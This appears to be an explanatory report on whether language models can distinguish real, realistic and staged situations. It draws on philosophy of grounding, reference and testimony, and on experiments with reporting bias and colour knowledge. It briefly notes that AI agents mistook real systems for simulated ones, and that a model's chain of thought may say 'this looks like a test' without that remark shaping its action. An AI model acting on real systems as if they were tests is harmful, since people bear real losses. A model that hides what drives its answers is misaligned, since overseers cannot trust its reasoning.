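# Whether AI systems can tell what is real or realistic without a taught, grounded notion of reality

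## What it means to tell what is real

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. It learns mostly from human writing, which mixes reports of fact with novels, jokes, lies, mistakes and nonsense, usually without labeling which is which. How well can such a system tell what is real? And when it succeeds, does it work out the distinction itself or adopt it from the people who wrote its training text?

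Suppose someone gives a model three short texts, with nothing to show where they come from, and asks which of them describe the actual world. The first is a news item about a ferry company that has cancelled its evening sailings because of high wind. The second is from a novel, in which a harbour master chalks much the same cancellation on a board. The third is computer output reporting that a command has deleted 412 records from a customer database. All three describe ordinary events. The novelist took care to make the harbour realistic, and the computer output would look the same if an engineer had run the command on a practice copy full of invented customers.

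### Four judgements in one question

A claim is true if it matches the facts, so "the evening ferry sailed" is true only if the ferry sailed. An event is possible if the laws of nature allow it, so the ferry's cancellation was possible even if it never happened. A scene is realistic if it could well exist or happen, judging by what usually does. Whether a situation is real or staged is a separate question, which depends on whether the database, the customers and the person typing are what they appear to be.

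*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts descriptions of events into four modal categories. Chilling a drink with ice is probable. Chilling it with snow is improbable, because it could happen but seldom does. Chilling it with fire is impossible, because it breaks a law of nature, and chilling it with "yesterday" is inconceivable, because no change in the laws of nature would make the phrase meaningful. Replacing ice with snow therefore makes the event less realistic but not impossible. None of the four categories settles whether a description is true, and most false statements in a newspaper describe probable events.

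These judgements can give different answers about the same thing. In January 1919 a storage tank burst in Boston and the wave of molasses killed 21 people, but a reader who met this true event in a novel might well find it unrealistic. A forged bank message about a card payment of £41.20 is as realistic as the forger could make it, but there was no payment and the bank never wrote. A system that judged truth by realism alone would get both cases wrong. Output can also be accurate when the situation is staged. The command did delete 412 records from the practice database, as reported, but no customer lost anything. Mistaking a real system for a staged one can do far more damage than the reverse. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) made this mistake in 2026 when they called real systems simulated.

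General knowledge helps a lot in judging whether something is possible or realistic. It is almost no help with last night's ferry, which requires information about that ferry, and only slightly more help with the database, which requires knowing what the command was connected to. A high score on one of these judgements is therefore weak evidence about the others. This is easy to forget when an experiment on impossible sentences appears under a headline about "knowing what is real".

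### How a model learns

Developers first split text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the tokens so far to estimate a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares this estimate with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable in that context and the rest less probable. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière write in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that tokens which occur in similar contexts end up with vectors that are close together.

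This procedure does not check sentences against the world. If a historian writes that a king died in his bed and a novelist writes that his brother poisoned him, each continuation counts as correct in its own document. The mixture of fact and fiction does not reliably favour fact, either. Lepori and colleagues point out that the internet overrepresents unlikely events and holds innumerable pages about fantastical universes. Still, a model can reduce its errors by picking up signs of what kind of document it is in, since a dateline and a chapter heading call for different continuations. Prediction therefore rewards separating fact from fiction, but only as far as this helps the model guess what an author wrote.

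Developers call this stage pretraining. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 independent experts. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

Experimenters can measure what a base model expects without asking it anything. They compute a sentence probability by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens:

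$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 give a product of 0.01. In practice people add the logarithms of the probabilities, which ranks sentences in the same order and avoids very small numbers. Adding a token can never raise the product, so a long true sentence will usually score below a short false one, and a rare word also lowers the score. Experimenters deal with this by comparing sentences that differ in a word or two. In one pair used by Lepori and colleagues, someone bakes a cake inside a freezer in one sentence and inside a sigh in the other. Even then, the score measures how expected the wording is, which depends on much more than whether the event is possible.

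Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions and carries out tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge its outputs and the training rewards the kind they prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program works. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The chain of thought may give the model's grounds for calling something real or fake, but it does not necessarily report what drives the answer. For example, a model can write "this looks like a test" without the remark affecting what it then does.

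### Where a notion of reality could enter

Training text is one way an AI system could learn about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a later blog post also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that text bears the world's imprint because creatures who live in the world produce it. For example, people write about cancelled ferries alongside storms because ferries are cancelled in real storms. But competent novels contain the same pattern, so a system can learn what is realistic from it much more readily than what is real.

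Image collections are also mixed, even though a photograph's pattern comes from whatever was in front of the lens. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists computer graphics alongside photographs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière put most weight on ratings for factual answers. When fine-tuning favours internal states because they help the model give accurate answers, success depends on how the world is, not only on what an author wrote next. But much depends on how the rater judges answers. A rater who checks an encyclopedia is still relying on another text, and one who rewards whatever sounds right teaches the model to prefer realistic answers, whether or not they are true.

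Feedback from tools depends least on anyone's opinion, because a program runs or crashes regardless of what people have written about it. Such feedback is plentiful for code and mathematics, where developers can automate the check, but scarce for most topics in the news.

The leading models of 2026 from OpenAI and Anthropic no longer learn from text alone. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, lists the highest bracket on the form for every medium, meaning more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and of video. OpenAI adds that transcripts, captions or metadata stand in for part of this material, so some of the sound and video reached the model as words. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives the same brackets for text and images, and no audio or video.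 For the newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI again lists public datasets in all four media, while the model page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives text and images as the inputs and text as the only output.

Some of the training text is also generated by other models, which puts it further from the world than human writing, because what it conveys about the world comes through another model's training. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI used its earlier GPT-5.4 to generate some of the data for GPT-5.5.

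"Text-only" therefore describes both a limiting case, which is useful in argument because it rules out every source of information except text, and a class of laboratory models. That class includes GPT-2 and OLMo-2, two of the model families that Lepori and colleagues examine. Researchers still have good reasons to use these models. OLMo-2, for example, comes with copies saved at regular points in its training, so researchers can see when a given distinction appears. Results from such models do not automatically carry over to GPT-6 Astra, in either direction.

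### Grounding

Grounding, in the broad sense, is a connection between a system's symbols or internal states and things outside language. Researchers use the word for different connections, which causes a fair amount of the dispute about language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, one of which lies entirely within language.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
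| Referential | A representation and the thing in the world that it is about | The word "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A concept and representations of perception or movement | "Football" and the sight of a pitch or the movement of a kick |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried", "male" |
| Communicative | What one speaker means and what another understands | A listener asks for an unclear remark again, until both agree on its sense |
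| Epistemic | An expression and a store of information | A patient's symptoms and the medical rules in MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood infections |

On their account, only referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it represents. The other four kinds connect representations to each other, and don't explain how any representation came to be about anything. Whether a system that learns from text can have referential grounding is the old symbol grounding problem in a new form.

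Grounding is different from telling what is real. A person can refer to Paris and still believe a false story about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models have referentially grounded states, but they explicitly decline to claim that these models have any conception of truth or falsity. Skill at sorting does not establish grounding either. A clerk who knows no English could accurately separate English novels from English newspapers by their page layout.

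### Own or borrowed

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues strongly that language models borrow their distinction between real and unreal from people. On its account, people ground their language in the world, which leaves structure in what they write, and a model inherits that structure without any capacity for grounding of its own. This claim is hard to test because an inherited distinction and an independent one could produce the same answers on every ordinary question. Any difference would have to be found in cases where the texts don't match the world.

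Two questions can help judge whether a system can tell what is real. The first is whether its verdict changes when the texts change but the world does not. The second is whether its verdict changes when evidence from the world contradicts the texts. This is a working test devised for this report, not taken from the works named above.

Developers could train a model on several thousand invented articles about the collapse of a bridge that is still standing. If the model then answers that the bridge is down, the articles have changed its judgment. The developers could next give it a photograph, taken that morning, of traffic crossing the bridge. If the model retracts its claim that the bridge collapsed, its judgment depends on something besides the articles, but if it dismisses the photograph as old or faked, the articles still determine its judgment.

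People also take most of what they know from others, which matters when judging the model on the first result. A sensible person who had read several thousand articles about the collapse would believe in it too. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that people learn about quarks and ancient cities through testimony, diagrams, instruments and books, so dependence on others cannot by itself show that a notion of reality is second-hand. They grant that a substantial difference remains, because language models depend completely on such sources. A person who began to doubt the articles, for example, could go to the river and check.

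A text-only model has no equivalent of the walk. A model with tools has one, but how close it is depends on the tool. A camera on the bridge is close to going and looking, whereas a web search may only bring back the same articles. The photograph counts as evidence from the world because the bridge itself helped to produce it, even though it reaches the model as numbers, just as the articles do. The habit of trusting a fresh photograph over a pile of articles is harder to classify as the model's own or borrowed, since a model could have picked it up from human writing about how to check a story. A model might then use its own evidence but a borrowed method to revise its verdict, much as people do when they apply what a teacher taught them, so "own" and "borrowed" are better treated as matters of degree.

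## Whether words learned from text are about the world, and whose meaning they carry

Asking whether a model is right about a bridge assumes that the word "bridge" in its output refers to bridges. Some philosophers and linguists deny this for any system that has learned from text alone. If they are right, the sentence "the bridge has collapsed" becomes a claim about a bridge only when a person reads it, and the model has no judgment of its own that could be right or wrong. Its output could still be accurate nearly all the time, just as a printed timetable can be accurate without having beliefs about trains.

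### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990 for formal symbol systems, which manipulate symbols by explicit rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. A pocket calculator turns "7 × 8" into "56" in roughly this way, and its users interpret the marks as numbers. Harnad asked how meaning could become "intrinsic to the system, rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes him.

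Stevan Harnad imagined a learner who has nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more characters. The definitions are circular, as in a dictionary with two entries where "wet" means "covered in water" and "water" means "the liquid that makes things wet". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) uses graph theory to study real dictionaries as networks of words defined by other words, and concludes that some of the words must get their meaning from nonverbal information outside the dictionary. In humans, this information comes through the senses and the body, or is innate.

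Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, brought the problem to language models. They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as ink marks, bytes or the movements of a speaker's mouth. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what people use the expressions to get across:

$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of intents, and each pair $(e,i)$ in $M$ matches an expression with an intent it can convey. Understanding $e$ means recovering $i$. A learner that only predicts text sees many expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn $M$, however much text it gets.

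In their best-known illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other telegraph messages over an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one castaway will answer the other. It still could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. The octopus then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. It handles small talk well, but when she describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only send back the sort of praise that used to follow similar messages. When she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it cannot give her a useful answer.

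The dictionary and the octopus support the same argument:

1. A learner that has only text receives expressions and the patterns in which they occur.
2. Those patterns do not settle which things the expressions refer to.
3. An expression is about a thing, for the one who uses it, only if something available to that user settles which thing it is.
4. Therefore the learner's expressions are not about anything for the learner, and human readers supply whatever meaning its output has.

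Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would reveal its lack of meaning by failing a sufficiently sensitive test. When they gave GPT-2 the bear message, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that models now often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and they rewrote the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. The new version is harder to refute, but only because it no longer predicts a failure, so no score on a language test can count for or against it.

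The argument is also narrower than people often assume. Bender and Koller grant that a system might learn some meaning from data that contains more than form. For example, they accept that the tests programmers write alongside their code offer partial grounding to a learner equipped to interpret them, because the tests pair inputs with correct outputs. The leading models of 2026 learn from images and ratings as well as text, so Bender and Koller's argument, as stated, does not cover them.

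Bender and Koller's argument is also not about truth. They warn against confusing what a speaker means with the facts, since speakers lie and make mistakes, and they allow that a speaker's intent can concern a purely hypothetical world.

Harnad's *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (December 2025) distinguishes direct from indirect grounding. A learner grounds a word directly by learning its category through trial and error, as someone learns to tell ripe fruit from unripe by picking and eating it. A learner can ground a word indirectly through a definition if the learner already understands the words in it. Harnad estimates that a person may need to ground as few as 1,000 words directly before definitions can supply the rest.

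A definition can ground a word for a learner even if it means nothing to its source. A child who knows what horses and stripes are can learn what a zebra is from a teacher, a dictionary or a language model, although on Harnad's view neither the dictionary nor the model has any grounding. The child can also learn that a unicorn is a horse with a horn. Both words are then grounded for the child, who still can't tell from the definitions which animal exists.

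### Meaning from relations, reference from history

In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a word can mean something without being linked to a thing. They hold that a concept's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts. On this view, someone who knows that a widow is a woman whose spouse has died, and who draws the right conclusions from this, understands the concept even if she has never met a widow. The word "unicorn" means something even though it refers to nothing. Because these relations are between internal states, Piantadosi and Hill add, finding out whether a model has concepts requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, not just its training data or objective.

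Experiments show that language models can learn some of the world's structure from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe one in which Patel and Pavlick gave models a few colour words with their red-green-blue codes, such as 255, 0, 0 for red, and then asked for the codes of other colour words. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, did well. Li and colleagues compared 12 models that had seen only text with 14 that had seen only images, and could learn precise linear mappings between the internal spaces of the two kinds. The match was better for larger models. How much of the world's structure text can reveal in principle is a question for theorems, though what blind people know about colour also bears on it.

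The difficulty is that the same relations can hold among many different sets of things. A sketch of three dots in a row, with one between the other two, fits three towns on a railway line, three beads on a string and three stars. The sketch alone doesn't determine which of them it depicts. The mathematician Max Newman made the general point in 1928 that, given enough objects, one can always define relations among them that fit a given structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore ask what picks out the network of concepts appropriate for our world from indefinitely many coherent ones. They allow an exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in their logical role.

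Novels make this objection especially hard to answer here. A careful novelist makes the parts of an invented harbour relate to each other as they would in a real one, so that storms stop the ferries and ferries bring the post. Piantadosi and Hill can explain how a model's concept of a harbour has meaning in both cases, but their theory doesn't account for the difference between the two harbours because the explanation doesn't depend on it.

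Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), argue that the individual user of a word need not fix what it refers to. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam, one of its founders, said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could tell them apart. Saul Kripke argued that a name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that leads back to its original bearer, so someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist can still refer to him.

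Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words may refer to things in the world because the text in its training set has a history of use that connects it with people and places, and this connection may be enough. If ants crawling over sand happened to trace a sentence about a mathematician, the marks would refer to nobody, because nothing connects them with him.

Kripke's chain, however, continues only if whoever picks up a name intends to use it for the same person as the speaker they got it from. A man who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark starts a new chain. A model would need something that serves the same function as this intention, and it is an open question whether the habit of using a name much as the training text does is enough.

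Even if it is enough, the word in the output might refer to Napoleon much as the word in a photocopied letter does, where the reference is the letter-writer's and not the photocopier's. Externalism gives a reasonable answer to whether a model's words refer, but it leaves open whose reference they carry.

### Selection for carrying information

Coelho Mollo and Millière want to show that a model's internal states can be about the world regardless of how human readers interpret its output. They take two conditions for this from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents by what the state is for. The state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

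Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke does not represent fire, because carrying that information is not its function. Certain nerve cells in the visual part of the brain respond to edges in front of the eyes, and evolution preserved them because they did. When such a cell fires and there is no edge, it fails to perform its function and so misrepresents the scene. Without appealing to a history of selection, it is hard to explain how a representation can be wrong.

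The world's influence on human writing could meet the information requirement, though only through a long causal chain. The selection requirement is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards only guessing tokens, which are pieces of language. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that the ratings for factual accuracy give the selected states a function that involves the world, on their theory. A false answer is then a failure of that function, but a system can fail often and still represent the world. For example, evolution favours a prey animal that takes every rustle for a predator, even though it misrepresents most rustles.

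Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. They think this is most plausible in formal domains such as board games, where tracking the position on the board helps a model predict the next legal move.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what is gained by arguing that a model's words are about the world, if this isn't meant as evidence of understanding. One answer is that a model's state can then be wrong about something, such as a bridge, whereas a string that is about nothing can only be improbable.

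On this theory, cameras and bodies matter less than one might expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of such a recording. The network would have rich links between words, sights and movements. But like a language model, it would learn by predicting records that people had produced, and would never interact with the things themselves. A language model also gains no new ability to refer to things when engineers attach it to a robot arm that another program controls. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) grants that Bender and Koller's scepticism is partly justified, but stresses that on this account reference doesn't require direct causal contact with the world.

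In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (published in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023), Cojocariu accepts that training selects a model's internal states, but argues that it selects them for leading to suitable language. A frog, by contrast, goes hungry if its eye responds to shadows instead of flies, so its survival depends on the same world that its states are about. Human raters do care about facts, but the model receives only a number that reflects their judgement of a text. Cojocariu concludes that the connection with the world belongs to the raters, and that the model's is only borrowed from them.

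He adds that ancestry is different from coupling. The frog's cells stop responding when the fly is gone, but nothing in a model changes when a fire goes out, even though fires are among the distant causes of its parameters. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. They soon use "outside" differently, because outside is now a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for some fresh air until someone trains it on what they write.

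The Mars story fairly describes a model that gets no news after its training. But a person on Earth who had not heard about the settlement would give the same advice, and a model that reads about the vacuum in its instructions can take account of it at once. Cojocariu's point holds for the trained parameters, which depend on text and not on the weather. It is weaker for a model that receives current readings from instruments, and for one that developers reward when its program runs correctly, because that reward does not depend on a rater's opinion of the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that some recent robot models learn from perception, action and success together, so that training keeps states because they help the robot change its surroundings in the intended way. Cojocariu would still object that learning in parallel from batches of data is no substitute for a creature's own sequence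 of encounters, in which something is at stake for it.

The frog example also illustrates an older problem for teleosemantics. Frogs snap at pellets as well as flies, so evolution may have selected a state that means "fly" or one that means "small dark moving thing". Because the two nearly always coincide in a pond, the history of selection may not determine which meaning is correct. Training on ratings has the same problem, because what is true and what a careful rater accepts as true also coincide most of the time. Training could have selected states for tracking either one, and only false claims that convince raters would distinguish them.

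Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that what a model's internal states represent is partly or wholly alien to human concepts. Suppose one state is active for news reports and inactive for novels. Researchers might label it "real", even though training kept it because it tracks news agencies' writing style. The state would be about something, and it would be the model's own in the sense that no person taught it. But it would be the wrong state to use for checking whether a ferry sailed.

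### Solving the problem or getting round it

Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé hold that language models do not solve the grounding problem and do not need to. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* they compare two ways in which a person can get from a question to an answer. Let $h$ be the person's situation, including what they know and what they want to find out. By consulting human writing and interpreting it, the person can arrive at a set of propositions, $P_{\text{human}}(h)$. By prompting a model and interpreting its output, the person arrives at another set, $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$. The model's answer is sound if

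$$P_{\text{AI}}(h)\subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h),$$

which means that it contains nothing that an idealised reader could not have drawn from reliable human texts. Any proposition that falls outside the human set is a hallucination.

This definition measures a model against human content, not directly against the world. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé point out that an output can be free of hallucination and still be false, if the error was already in the human content. A hallucination, under this definition, can also be true by accident. Soundness in this sense is therefore only as reliable a guide to what is real as the texts are.

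The framework also shows what a cautious answer looks like when a prompt is ambiguous. Suppose that two people type the same question about the fall of a bridge, one about a novel and the other about the town in which the novelist set it. In the novel the bridge falls, in the town it stands, and in both it is made of iron. If the model cannot tell which of the two is asking, the only answers that are safe for both lie in the overlap of their two sets:

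$$P_{\text{human}}(h_1)\cap P_{\text{human}}(h_2)$$

The model may reply that the bridge is iron. To add more, it has to find out whether the person means the story or the town.

The human side of the diagram has an arrow that the model's side lacks, which runs directly from the person to the possible worlds and represents experience. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé conclude that a model gets round the grounding problem by exploiting content that people have already grounded. Harnad agrees that the model relies on this content, but he calls it cheating rather than getting round the problem, because in his view the model passes a verbal test with a superhuman collection of crib notes.

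However, the diagram alone cannot establish that the meaning is second-hand, because it assigns the interpretation of the output to the user. Coelho Mollo and Millière would add an arrow from the model's internal states to the world, and Floridi, Jia and Tohmé disagree with them about whether it belongs there. The basic diagram also doesn't cover a model that takes a reading from a camera or runs a program to see what happens.

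### Libraries, imitators and actors

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald call the view that models only pass on other people's meaning "bibliotechnism". The meaning in a library all comes from the people who wrote its texts, and a photocopier or printing press adds none of its own. Lederman and Mahowald defend bibliotechnism against the objection that models produce sentences nobody has written before. They argue that even a new text can inherit its meaning from the human texts on which it depends.

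Cojocariu reports that in models' internal spaces, sentences about a particular dog on a particular couch lie closer together than general statements about dogs do. His explanation is that people write differently about things in front of them than about things in general, and that the model reproduces the difference. He names no models and gives no figures, so this is more a suggestion than a finding. If he is right, a model's text can show signs of first-hand experience that only the original writers had.

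Lederman and Mahowald see another problem for bibliotechnism in new names. Suppose that a model searching a company's server logs finds a fault that nobody has noticed and calls it "the Tuesday leak" in its notes. No human text has ever used this name for this fault, so the name can't have inherited its reference from one. A defender of bibliotechnism could reply that the name is short for a description, and that all the description's words are inherited. But someone or something still made those words refer to that fault before any engineer had read the notes.

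If the model had beliefs, desires and intentions, it could refer to the Tuesday leak simply by intending to. Lederman and Mahowald observe that some philosophers would accept that it has them. Interpretationists hold that a system has such attitudes if and only if assuming that it does explains its behaviour well. Even very simple creatures may meet this standard, which is not a test of consciousness. Anyone who finds the standard too low needs another explanation of how the model could refer to the leak.

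Developmental psychology offers a comparison similar to the one with libraries. Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik, in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), describe models as cultural technologies, which make it easier for people to pass on what they know. They contrast this transmission with the search for truth, in which a child looks, experiments and revises her ideas. One of their tasks was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler is the object most often used with a compass, but the teapot is the one that works. Children were good at finding such solutions, and the models tested were worse at it. Those models are long out of date, so the result is poor evidence about the models of 2026, but the contrast between transmission and the search for truth does not depend on it.

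Henry Farrell, Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans extend the idea in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025). They compare models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all reorganise information spread across many people. For example, people use a market price as a summary of what thousands of buyers and sellers know, without asking whether the price itself knows anything.

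The cultural account describes pretraining well. It fits less well when a model is trained on whether its programs run, because the results change the model, whereas a library's holdings do not change when a recipe in one of its books fails. For most questions about people, places and events, though, the account still seems close to the truth.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds give a different answer to the question of whose meaning the words carry. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), they suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, and they illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fair chooses an object at the start and answers with it in mind. A model only has to keep its answers consistent. Because it hasn't chosen an object, it may reveal a different one that fits the earlier answers equally well if the user has it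 generate the final answer again.

On this account, a judgement about what is real belongs to the character the model is playing. A model writing the next chapter of the novel will have the bridge fall, and the same model will tell a tourist that the bridge is open, though neither the training text nor the world has changed. Experiments on whether a model can tell fact from fiction therefore have to keep the role constant. They also have to allow for post-training, which makes the role of truthful assistant much more stable than the others. Shanahan and his co-authors recognise that role play can still have real consequences. For example, a character with access to a bank account can transfer real money.

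### Testimony and checking

Borrowing the meanings of words from other people does not by itself stop a model's words from being about the world, since many of our own words are borrowed too. Most people have never been in contact with enriched uranium, to take an example from Coelho Mollo and Millière, yet what they say about it is about uranium. On this view, a model relies on testimony and passes it on, as people do.

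People do not learn everything in this way, though. Bender and Koller cite studies in which toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned the name of a thing from someone who was attending to it with them, but not from a speaker behind a screen. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Testimony seems to need a base to build on, which a text-only model lacks. Harnad's base is his 1,000 words, and Cojocariu's is the knowledge of cats a child already has when she first hears the word "cat".

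The disagreement is over whether a system that borrows knowledge must also start with some first-hand knowledge of its own. Harnad and Cojocariu say it must. Coelho Mollo and Millière say it is enough for the chain of borrowing to lead back to people who have first-hand knowledge. Their case is better on the narrow question of reference, since it is hard to see why a word should lose its referent because someone else fixed it.

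First-hand knowledge matters more when someone wants to check a claim. A person who walks to the river to check whether a bridge is standing must be able to recognise a standing bridge. The octopus lacked this ability to match a word with the thing in front of it. A model that has learned from photographs may have some of this ability, but a text-only model has none.

People check very little of what they hear. They can get by this way because somebody has usually checked already, and anyone who becomes suspicious can check again. A report that a ferry was cancelled can be traced back to someone who stood on the quay or worked for the company, while a harbour master in a novel can be traced back only to the novelist. Whether a name belongs to a real person likewise depends on how the name was first used, and its later uses can look the same for real and invented people.

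How useful it is to be able to check a claim therefore depends on the subject. It is most useful for last night's ferry, because a phone call to the company will settle the question. It is less useful for the distant past. Napoleon's name traces back to a real man and Sherlock Holmes's to Arthur Conan Doyle, but an ordinary reader today can't visit Austerlitz in 1805 or the consulting rooms in Baker Street. Like the model, she relies on what historians and critics have written.

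## What theory says can be learned about the world from text alone

How much of the world could an ideal learner recover from human writing alone, with unlimited data and computing power? One difficulty, which precedes any theorem, is that people do not write about things in proportion to how often they happen.

### A skewed sample

Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) compares phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text to show how large this mismatch can be.

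| More common in text | Count | Less common in text | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "murdered" | 2,843,529 | "breathed" | 725,034 |
| "was late" | 368,922 | "was on time" | 23,997 |
| "won the race" | 66,011 | "lost the race" | 10,430 |
| plane crashes and accidents | 603,933 | motorcycle crashes and accidents | 269,158 |

A program that used these counts to estimate how often things happen would rate murder as more common than breathing. It would also rate plane crashes as more common than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes per mile travelled in the United States in 2006.

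Gordon and Van Durme explain the bias by the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Nobody mentions that a man has two legs, because the listener already assumes it. People also prefer to write about what interests them. Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in its knowledge base from that time was.

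But writers often reveal what they take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. A learner that picks up such clues might therefore avoid being misled by reporting bias, unlike one that only counts how often things are mentioned.

### The colour of bananas

Colour is a convenient test because people agree on the colour of a banana but seldom mention it. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people how often each of 521 common objects has each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with phrase counts and the predictions of text-only models such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the models'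 predictions correlated with the phrase counts at about 63 and with people's judgements at 40 to 43. For objects with one typical colour, the best model was right 42.9% of the time, slightly less often than the phrase counts were.

Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can learn. A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave the same test to much larger text-only models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* After five worked examples, the largest GPT-3 model chose the right colour for 82.3% of the single-colour objects, and Google's PaLM for 80.8%. As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, its agreement with people rose from 52.6 to 66.2, while its agreement with the phrase counts fell slightly.

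So the earlier result reflected a limit of the small models, which had failed to extract information that was in the text. How the large models succeeded is less clear. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned what words like "most" imply, or may have remembered longer passages that give the usual colour.

Adding images does not automatically remove the bias, because models often learn to connect images with words through captions, and people leave things out of captions too. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a large collection of images from the web, use a phrase such as "left of" to describe something visible in the image. Models trained on this collection did not get better at spatial relations as they and their training data grew. When the right caption contained "not", they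 did worse than guessing, because they tended to ignore the word.

Kamath and colleagues offer a reason why scale helped with colour but not with these. Black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour, so a learner can work out "black" from many captions, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". Asking people for the missing information works better than scale. When they told people to mention what was absent from a picture, 52 of 100 captions contained a negation, compared with 2 under an ordinary instruction. Commercial models from 2024 did much better on the spatial test, but their makers do not disclose the training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether scale or better captions made the difference.

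### Which expressions mean the same

Unlike these experiments on particular models, *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) analyzes what any learner could learn. It uses programming languages, where meaning has an exact definition. The tests that Bender and Koller accepted as partial grounding contain assertions, lines such as `assert x == 3`, which stop the program if the two sides differ. Programmers usually expect their assertions to hold, so a large body of code contains a great deal of evidence about which expressions have the same value.

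The theory gives the learner more than any real body of code could. It may ask whether two expressions $e$ and $e'$ have the same value in a context $\kappa$, meaning the text around them, and it always gets the right answer:

$$\aleph_L(e,e'\mid\kappa)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } [\![e\mid\kappa]\!]_L=[\![e'\mid\kappa]\!]_L\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $[\![e\mid\kappa]\!]_L$ is the value of $e$ in the context $\kappa$ in the language $L$. The learner has to turn each expression into a representation after finitely many questions. It succeeds, or "emulates" the language, if a second program can then use the representations, without asking any more questions, to decide whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context.

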